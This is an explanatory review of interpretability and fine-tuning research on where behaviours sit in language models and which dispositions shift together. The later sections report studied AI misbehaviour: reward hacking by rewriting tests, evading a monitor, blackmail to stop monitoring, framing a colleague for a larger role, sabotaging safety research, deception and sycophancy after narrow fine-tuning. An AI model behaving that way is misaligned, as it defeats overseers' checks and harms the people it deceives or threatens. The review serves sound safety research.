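One set of networks had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, and was about 87.2% accurate on each task. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion, roughly chance, and to 83.6% on color. Removing the color block cut accuracy to 55.8% on color and 84.6% on motion. The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so these averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This result used a linear map. With individual neurons or a rotation, the index was close to zero.

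The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared a task that requires responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with one that requires picking the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose outputs are always positive, and others used tanh neurons, whose outputs range from −1 to 1.

| Double dissociation index | Individual neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
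|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus networks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh networks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers concluded that the tanh networks were not modular, and an analysis of individual neurons supports that conclusion. Searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. But a rotation or a linear map can disrupt one task much more than the other.

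A flexible enough map might separate any two tasks, so Saha and colleagues tested controls in ten of the motion-and-color networks. The trained maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The index should be low for pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, and it never exceeded 0.052 for such pairs, even with the most favorable settings. But removing the residual block from the motion-and-color networks reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so those tasks also share some computation.

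These networks also illustrate the difference between information a network contains and information it uses. Saha and colleagues found single directions that explained over three quarters of the variation in the strength of the motion and color signals, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

That difference limits what their results on language models can show. The abstract mentions ablation, but the experiments on vision and language models only tested whether similar items lie close together in each subspace. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntax subspace was better than the meaning subspace at finding sentences with the same grammar. Its relative advantage was 33% when the subspaces had to consist of whole neurons, 85% after a rotation and 94% after a linear map. Information about grammar and meaning can therefore be separated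 in this model, but the model may not use the two kinds of information separately.

Saha and colleagues' argument also applies to claims about values, though they did not study them. If disabling a set of neurons makes a model both less honest and less kind, honesty and kindness could still occupy separate subspaces. An angle of less than 90 degrees between two value directions doesn't show that they share a function either, since a linear map may separate them. Finding such a map requires labeled examples of both functions, so a researcher has to decide in advance which values to look for. Even perfectly separable values could interfere during fine-tuning, because ordinary training can change both subspaces.

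### Damage from the ablation itself

Ablation can also make a component look important when it is not. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom exactly zero, so setting one to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If performance then falls, the model may have needed the component, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the later layers.

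A component that outputs 5 for every input carries no information about the text. But if later layers have adapted to it, replacing the 5 with a 0 could break the model. A researcher who tested only honesty would then mistake it for an honesty component. Replacing the output with its average, 5, would avoid this error. Averages can mislead too, since a component that outputs either −5 or 5 can average 0, a value it never produces. Activation patching instead uses the component's output on a contrasting input, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". Hanna and colleagues know of no similar technique for weights.

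The ablations in the motion-and-color networks also set values to zero, but the artifact is unlikely to explain their results. An unfamiliar state should have harmed both tasks, but each ablation left one of them almost unchanged.

Ablating weights can do far more general damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed the roughly 1% of weights in Qwen2.5-7B that mattered most across several languages. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged would do badly on almost any test, so a low score on a particular one is weak evidence of where the model stores anything.

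Hanna and colleagues add that an ablation can show that a part is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. They therefore looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task when everything else is ablated. Across five language models and ten tasks, the circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little. Yet a circuit for one grammatical task performed other grammatical tasks better than tasks such as reasoning. Counting shared parts therefore led to a different conclusion about what the tasks have in common than testing what the parts can do.

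### Controls for an interference study

Suppose training a model to flatter also makes it hide its own mistakes, and a researcher suspects a shared component. Disabling the component weakens both behaviors. The researcher should also disable many randomly chosen parts of the same size, one at a time, because the result for any single part could fall in either tail of Juola and Plunkett's bell curve. The random parts should also match the component in other ways that affect the amount of damage, as Saha and colleagues' random maps matched the stretching of the trained ones.

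Interventions of the same size can do different amounts of damage. When Cui and colleagues removed 1% of the weights, the models' overall function stayed largely intact if those weights were especially important for a single language, but not if they came from the shared core. It is better to vary the strength of each intervention and compare runs in which the targeted behavior has changed by the same amount than to match interventions by size. The resulting curves also help expose resource artifacts.

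The natural comparison for the training run is benign fine-tuning, in which the researcher trains another copy of the model on the same topics, in the same format and for the same number of steps, but without the flattery. Only the difference between the two copies counts as an effect of flattery. This comparison matters most for refusals, which harmless training data can weaken on its own, as Springer and colleagues discuss.

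Every row of the matrix should come with a check of general capabilities, such as arithmetic, factual knowledge and coherence, to detect general damage. This check can miss the kind of drift that Thede and colleagues found.

The reverse intervention is to train the model to hide its mistakes and see whether it flatters more. A shared component should usually produce some effect in this direction too, but the effects in the two directions need not be equal. The optimizer can make influence asymmetric, and unlearning experiments have also given asymmetric results. Training the model to flatter less is another useful test. If it then becomes more open about its mistakes, general damage is an unlikely explanation, because there is no obvious reason damage would make a model more candid.

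The most direct test is to repeat the flattery training twice, once protecting the supposed shared component and once protecting a random component of the same size. Researchers have tried a version of this on abilities by freezing components. If protecting the supposed shared component leaves the model able to learn flattery but stops it from hiding its mistakes, and protecting the random component makes no such difference, that is good evidence that the shared component links the two behaviors. The test is informative only if the model still learns the flattery, a condition that Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace did not meet.

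## Do shared components predict which abilities degrade together?

Li and colleagues ran a version of the freezing test on three ordinary abilities: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. These tasks have right answers, so a lower score clearly means the ability has degraded. If shared components cannot predict interference on these tasks, they are unlikely to predict it for flattery or deception.

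### Finding the components a task uses

Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on one dataset at a time, then tested each fine-tuned model on the other datasets. The datasets were Yelp and SST-2 for reviews, SQuAD and CoQA for questions, and KDE4 and Tatoeba for translation.

The study used edge attribution patching to find the parts of a model that a task relies on. An edge is a link from the output of one component to the input of a later one. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer. The method compares an input such as "a sometimes tedious film" with a corrupted copy that has a placeholder in place of "tedious". Patching an edge means running the model on the original sentence but sending the signal from the corrupted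 copy along that one edge. The edge matters if patching it makes the model much less sure that the review is negative.

A model has too many edges to patch one at a time, so the method estimates every effect from slopes:

score = | average of ∇M · (a(x) − a(x′)) |

M is the model's margin for the right answer over the best wrong one, and ∇M is how quickly that margin changes with the signal entering the later component. The signal is a(x) for the original input and a(x′) when the edge carries the corrupted version. If the signal changes by 0.5 and ∇M is 4, the estimated effect on M is 2.

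Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges for each task. Patching those edges cut performance by 79–86%, while patching 400 random edges cut it by 44–67%. The chosen edges matter more than average, but the large losses from random edges mean the method does not cleanly separate a task from the rest of the model.

### Overlap and damage

Each of the six training datasets has four test datasets from the other two tasks, which gives 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks per model. Li and colleagues report that training on one task generally made the model worse at the other, and that performance fell more when the two tasks shared more of their top edges. They found this correlation in all four models, and it was 0.5 for GPT-2 Small.

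The results for individual pairs, which the paper also lists, support this less clearly. If every change among the 24 pairs counts as a loss, the correlation works out at about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but it is close to zero for GPT-2 Small and about −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. Some of the pairs show why:

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Overlap | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
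| GPT-2 Small | Yelp (reviews) | KDE4 (translation) | 41% | −55% |
| GPT-2 Small | KDE4 (translation) | Yelp (reviews) | 40% | −3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SST-2 (reviews) | Tatoeba (translation) | 34% | −99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yelp (reviews) | SST-2 (reviews) | 40% | +52% |
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 (reviews) | Yelp (reviews) | 8% | +89% |

In GPT-2 Small, Yelp and KDE4 overlapped about equally in both directions, but the damage was much greater in one direction than the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, the damage depended far more on the training task than on the overlap. Training on reviews cut question-answering and translation scores by 53–99%, while none of the other 16 pairs lost more than 30%, even though overlap covered much the same range in both groups. A model trained only to label reviews may keep producing labels when it should be translating. This output habit would do similar damage to any task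 that needs a longer answer.

Training on one dataset nearly always helped with the other when both belonged to the same task, although these pairs overlapped about as much as the harmful ones. The exception was Qwen2-0.5B, which got 10% worse at KDE4 after training on Tatoeba. So overlap may indicate that two tasks will affect each other, but not whether training on one will help or hurt the other. The 89% gain in Llama-2-7B, at an overlap of only 8%, shows that a small overlap does not rule out a large effect.

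*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that models learned concepts less well alongside closely related concepts than alongside unrelated ones, with a gap of 18.5 percentage points. Relatedness itself, rather than shared words, accounted for about 60% of the gap.

### Freezing the shared parts

A correlation between overlap and damage could arise without the shared parts causing anything, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They froze the components that two tasks had in common, fine-tuned the remaining weights on one task and tested the model on the other. Scores on the other task were higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried:

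| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Gain from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | translation | questions | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | questions | translation | 45.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | reviews | translation | 7.91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | reviews | questions | 41.93% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | questions | translation | 84.34% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | translation | questions | 44.47% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | translation | reviews | 2.05% |
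| Qwen2-0.5B | reviews | questions | 83.82% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | reviews | translation | 77.99% |

These gains are relative to the damaged score. If ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model with a tenth of its original score, an 84% gain raises the score to only 18% of the original.

This is better evidence than the correlation, but Li and colleagues do not report the most important control, which is freezing an equal number of random components. Freezing any large part of a model limits how far training can change it. They also give only the scores on the second task, so the frozen models may have forgotten less because they learned less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in Qwen2.5-3B. With reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its circuits and forgot less than with supervised fine-tuning, but it learned the new task more slowly.

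### How finely to divide the model

How much circuits overlap depends heavily on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits for different tasks using the Jaccard index, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLPs, any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had an index between 0.62 and 1.00 under a refined form of edge attribution patching. Two quite different tasks, Boolean logic and working out which person in a sentence receives an object, had identical circuits. Removing another task's circuit usually harmed a task about as much as removing its own. When the parts were single neurons, the index was at most 0.19, except for two closely related sets of science questions.

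Nearly all behaviors appear to share components when the components are large, but almost none do when the components are small. A claim that honesty and kindness use the same components therefore means little unless the researcher reports how large the components are and how much two unrelated behaviors overlap at that size.

Overlap between the activations for individual facts has been a better predictor. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) taught models new facts about four kinds of subject, some with meaningful names and others with random identifiers. Before training, it measured how much the new subjects' activations overlapped with those of subjects the model already knew. Ranking the four kinds by this overlap exactly matched ranking them by how much forgetting they caused. Random identifiers overlapped least with real names, and training on even a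 million new facts about them lowered the model's accuracy on old facts by only 0–4 percentage points. In the paper's simplified theory, forgetting increases with the learning rate and the total overlap, and decreases with the model's prior confidence in the old answer.

This experiment varied the overlap while keeping the task the same, so overlap was not confounded with output format as it was in Li and colleagues' pairs. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) instead varied the model and kept the data and training methods the same. Under all three unlearning methods, models with more separate representations lost less of what they were supposed to retain. So there is good evidence that shared structure contributes to interference, though a count of shared heads and MLPs may be too crude a measure of that structure.

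### Where a model changes most

Li and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning makes its largest changes in the layers that matter most for the task. They compared each head's attention pattern and each layer's activations before and after training. The activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most.

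A common shortcut is to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and look for the new behavior where the difference is largest. These results give reason to distrust that shortcut, but only indirectly, because Li and colleagues measured changes in attention and activations rather than weights. Late layers take in the changes made by earlier layers, so their activations can shift a lot even if their own weights barely change. A large change in any layer may also have little to do with the task.

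### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Researchers had met a similar problem with facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* examined 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. It located them with causal tracing, which starts by adding noise to the subject of a sentence. For example, adding noise to "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of" lowered the model's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring the original activations in a few layers at a time then shows which layers bring the answer back.

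The best-known editing method, ROME, rewrites one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. Editing layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in that answer's probability, and every other layer tested except the last achieved over 96%. Edits at layer 6 were no more successful for facts that tracing placed there, as they should have been if edits worked best where facts were stored. The correlation between the tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

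Tracing did little better for erasing or strengthening a fact. It helped most, though still only slightly, when the edit had to restore the right answer from the noisy input that tracing uses. The paper's explanation is that many layers could hold a fact, even though only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) tries to choose better locations to edit by distinguishing the MLPs that look up a fact from the later components that extract the answer. It argues that edits should target the lookup, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that is still in the residual stream. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, are more pessimistic. They searched for the best edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could change behavior as much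 as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the behavior is stored at that location.

Fine-tuning also edits a model, and gradient descent determines which weights change. If training on flattery makes a model hide its mistakes, changing those weights can affect both behaviors, but the model may not have used them to produce either one before. The components that matter for a behavior can also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against using locations found before post-training to guide later updates, although it finds that gradient-based methods can identify in advance some of the components that will matter afterwards.

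### Transplanting weights

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct way to find what fine-tuning added. The method runs the original model with some weights swapped in from the fine-tuned one, and the choice of weights can change at every token. Unlike activation patching, which overwrites whatever earlier layers have computed, grafting keeps that information and changes only what the model does with it.

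In one study, researchers taught four models invented facts about which actors had starred together. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and on the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the new knowledge. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. The models could therefore attach a new fact to the name while reading it or retrieve the fact just before answering, and in some cases either route was enough on its own.

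A further comparison separated learning the facts from learning the task. One model had seen sentences of the right form but not the facts in the direction tested, and a second had seen both. In Gemma and Llama 3, transplanting only the MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers from the second model into the first supplied most of the missing facts. The rest of the attention mechanism mattered mainly for knowing how to do the task. The same two routes appeared, more weakly, when Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films.

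The grafting method works with any pair of original and fine-tuned models, so it could help explain interference. If the smallest graft that restores flattery also makes the model hide its mistakes, training has probably changed something that affects both. If different grafts restore the two behaviors, training has probably made two separate changes. But some grafts make the model give most of its probability to common words such as "the", so this test would also need a check for general damage.

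### Models whose answer is known

All these methods look for a location that nobody knows in advance, so it is hard to tell when they are wrong. Gradient routing creates models in which the location is known. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) run each training example through the whole network as usual but let its gradients update only a chosen part. Restricting the updates also changes the interference. In the earlier example with two weights, g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 4), blocking updates to the first weight turns a rise of 0.2 in B's loss into a fall of 0.4.

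In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, through layers 6 to 18. Raising that number in the finished model made the model write about California. The number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed, an effect they call absorption. Once the chosen part contains something useful for related examples, the model uses it for those too and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

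Routing can also confine a disposition. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return its solution along with a test, and it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed. A monitor flagged this trick but missed two others. The researchers added two adapters to the model and let the flagged answers update only one of them. With both adapters on, the model used the trick in up to 38% of its answers. With that one adapter removed, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the model was trained without routing, removing the same adapter left it cheating about 22% of the time.

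Models like these could test whether interference shows where behaviors are stored. One researcher could route flattery and mistake-hiding to one adapter and refusal to another. A second researcher, who does not know the arrangement, would then fine-tune the model on each behavior and try to recover the grouping from the interference matrix. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a suitable design on a larger scale, with a separate module for each labeled kind of pre-training data. There appears to be no published test of interference-based localization against a known answer.

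Researchers have run related checks on knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) fixes where a model will store certain information before the model sees it, then scores how precisely unlearning methods target those weights. An earlier benchmark, INJ, also tests localization methods against known storage locations. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the methods tested on INJ could find neurons that contributed to a memorized passage, but that removing them often damaged other memorized passages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) comes closest to testing interference. It routed labeled examples of the material to be removed to certain weights. Unlabeled examples of that material then mostly updated the same weights, so gradients indicated the known location.

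The virology experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that inferring a location from damage will be harder. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The damage was greater on biology only after they had repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text. Even after brief retraining on two biology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The deletion alone would have suggested general damage, even though the experimenters had chosen the location themselves.

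## Which dispositions move together under narrow fine-tuning?

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the best-known interference between dispositions in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant writes code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

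GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, with almost the same cutoffs that Nadaf later used. By this measure, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of the answers to 48 preregistered questions.

In the most informative control, the user asks for the insecure code for teaching purposes, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. This model and the misaligned one learned to write the same code, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common ways of preventing emergent misalignment can merely hide it until something in the prompt triggers it, so a model that scores well on the standard questions may still be misaligned.

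Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment in four model families and trained a control on secure code. The scores below are averages over all answers the judge could score, including incoherent ones.

| Model | Alignment: original | Alignment: secure code | Alignment: insecure code | Coherence: secure code | Coherence: insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
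| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 | 96 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 | 77 | 43 |

GPT-4o is the clearest case because it lost 25 points of alignment and almost no coherence. Training on secure code reduced Qwen3's coherence at least as much as training on insecure code did, so general damage may explain some of its fall in alignment. Costa and Vicente excluded a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because it answered most questions with code. After training on insecure code, only 18 of its 240 answers could be scored.

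### Bad advice and reward hacking

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Even an adapter that writes along a single direction was enough to produce it. Insecure code produced it less reliably. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code misaligned only the variants built for programming.

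Losing the refusals added by safety training cannot fully explain why such training causes broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Its misalignment score started at 7% because of failures in a few narrow areas. After training on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o given the same training.

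Learning to reward hack has similar effects. Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, told models about possible cheats, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

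Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated this in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then gave it chances to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and to frame a colleague so that the company would give the AI a larger role. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

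When the system prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behavior here, the model still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that did not cheat. As with insecure code for teaching, the framing of the act determined whether other dispositions changed with it. But Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), in which such prompts had no measurable benefit.

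### Eight behaviors instead of one score

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) come close to filling in an interference matrix for dispositions. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 models. They tested eight behaviors with about 400 prompts per behavior, leaving out prompts on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers.

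They express a change in how often a model shows a behavior, from r to r′, as a share of the room left for it to rise:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% gives 0.2. The average shifts were:

| Behavior | Harmful training | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 |
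| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.04 | −0.02 |

General damage to the models is too small to explain most of the changes in the table. Training on the harmful datasets lowered scores on knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while training on the control datasets raised them by 0.1. However, the secure-code control failed for Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.28 on average, so some of the effect of insecure code on that model may come from training on code of any kind.

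The large figure for deception may overstate the change. The original models already failed 40–70% of the deception items, and dividing a later rise by the share they had left to fail makes it look bigger. In Gemma-4-31B, a rise of 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.43. The items also come from the MASK benchmark, which uses role-play, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this blurs the line between deceiving and following instructions.

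Harmful training affected one form of sycophancy much more than another. The models agreed more with users' political views (a shift of 0.25), but their responses to the question "Are you sure?" hardly changed (0.005). A researcher who used only the second test would have concluded that sycophancy was unaffected.

Domingues and colleagues also asked how many independent ways the eight behaviors varied. They used the participation ratio:

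PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The principal directions are perpendicular, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. With eight behaviors, the ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and 8 if it spreads evenly. The measured ratio was 1.63, and a single direction that raised all eight behaviors accounted for 77.5% of the variance.

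The low ratio shows that some models are more susceptible than others in general. It is much weaker evidence about which behaviors share machinery, because the calculation first subtracted each dataset's average, leaving mostly differences between models. A model that learns any harmful dataset more thoroughly will tend to shift more on every behavior, whatever connects those behaviors.

Deception and help with weapons moved most independently of the other behaviors. The judges also agreed least with a human annotator on these two, so measurement error could explain part of their independence. With only about 22 human-labeled items per behavior, it is hard to tell how much.

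### Judges, questions and models

The choice of judge can change a measured misalignment rate severalfold. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons between models seem more robust when the judges stay the same. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds, and the ranking of their eight models barely changed.

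A misalignment rate of a few percent is not enough to show that a harmful lesson has spread, because fine-tuning on harmless but odd data can produce a similar rate. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on scatological answers produced a rate of 4.5%. Betley and colleagues found a similar rate of 6% on their registered questions, although the models and questions differed.

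The choice of evaluation questions matters at least as much. Domingues and colleagues gave all 104 of their models the eight questions from the original experiment. The resulting rates tracked the overall size of the shift well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but did not indicate which behaviors had shifted. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions, even though it shifted discrimination by 0.18.

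That zero is surprising given the large effects Costa and Vicente found. Their training was probably stronger, since their learning rate for their Qwen models was 20 times as high. Weaker training can make two connected behaviors look separate.

Model size had no clear effect. Gemma-3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights shifted almost equally (0.22). Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, shifted by 0.31, while Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.57 and lost nearly 7 points of capability. Qwen3.8-27B did not shift, perhaps because its unusual architecture gave the adapter access to the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

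*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples that cause the most misalignment also differ between models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the data. A handful of aligned examples appeared to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the aligned and misaligned answers differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

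### Warmth and beneficial traits

Harmless training data can change dispositions other than the one being trained. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the assistant's replies in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. They suspected a side effect because people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and models learn from what people write.

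The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on questions about trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief, and to 12.1 when they also expressed emotion. But it was still 6.8 points when the message contained neither, so agreeing more with users explains only part of the gap.

Three of the models were also fine-tuned on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. Their error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points, so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to have caused the warm models' extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. These results are good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

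Training a model for some good traits can also improve others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health than a model that had the same amount of training on standard data. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

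In a stricter test, the 5% covered only health. That model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. On questions from the original emergent misalignment study, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

The improvements depended more on the reward than on the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same multi-subject conversations with different rewards, rewarding beneficial traits improved the model on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness did not significantly improve it on any.

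More frequent refusals do not explain the gains. The trained model refused more prompts in the alignment evaluations (23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the standard model), but on prompts that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also improved by 4.7 points on science questions and 7.1 points on programming. Improvement or damage to a model's general ability may change its scores on some alignment tests.

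Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a health benchmark fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 lost by a comparison model. But on general alignment questions it lost only 0.07, while the comparison model lost 0.46. So a model can learn a harmful behavior without its other dispositions changing much. The comparison model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

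| Trained behavior | What else changed | What did not change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Answers to unrelated questions became harmful | Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | Costa and Vicente |
| Insecure code for teaching | No broad change on the standard questions | Alignment on unrelated questions | Betley and colleagues |
| Harmful answers in 13 datasets | All eight behaviors, above all deception | Little change in capability or help with weapons | Domingues and colleagues |
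| Reward hacking | Blackmail, framing a colleague and other misconduct | None of these rose when the prompt permitted the cheating | Jose and Stastny |
| Warm replies | More errors and more agreement with false beliefs | Arithmetic, refusals of harmful requests and, in four of five models, MMLU | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Beneficial traits | Less deception and reward hacking, more refusals | Instruction-following | Jagadeesh and colleagues |

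### Where misalignment spreads

How far misalignment spreads is partly predictable before training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) locates the center of a harmful dataset in the original model's activations and measures each test prompt's distance from it. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the center. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A gradual decline in harmfulness with distance would be expected if values lie in a subspace, but it also fits a learned habit that weakens as prompts become less like the training data.

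Spread also depends on how well a model has learned a task. Natural tasks differ in many ways besides difficulty, so *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used an artificial language. Each prompt is a sequence of hidden steps, written in made-up tokens. A domain determines which steps can follow one another, and a task is a rule for choosing which steps to give as the answer. In one task, the "aligned" answer is the last step and the "misaligned" answer is the first.

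In one experiment, researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on five domains and six tasks, then taught it to give the aligned answer for every task in every domain. They then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer to one task in one domain, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other domains. Misalignment spread less for tasks on which the aligned model had been less accurate.

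Part of the reason could be that harder tasks are also harder to misalign. The researchers therefore divided the spread by the amount of misalignment in the training domain, and the pattern became weaker but remained. They suggest that a well-learned task may use the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others. A poorly learned task may use a separate computation for each domain.

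A low score in a new domain could have a simpler explanation, which is that the model lacks ability there. An answer counts as misaligned only if it correctly follows the second rule, and a model that is bad at a task will often follow neither rule. The comparison also covers only six tasks, and "misaligned" is just a label for one of two harmless answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training spreads than about values.

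The pre-training data also mattered. For the hardest task in a second artificial world, raising the share of misaligned examples in that data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the later spread, from 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

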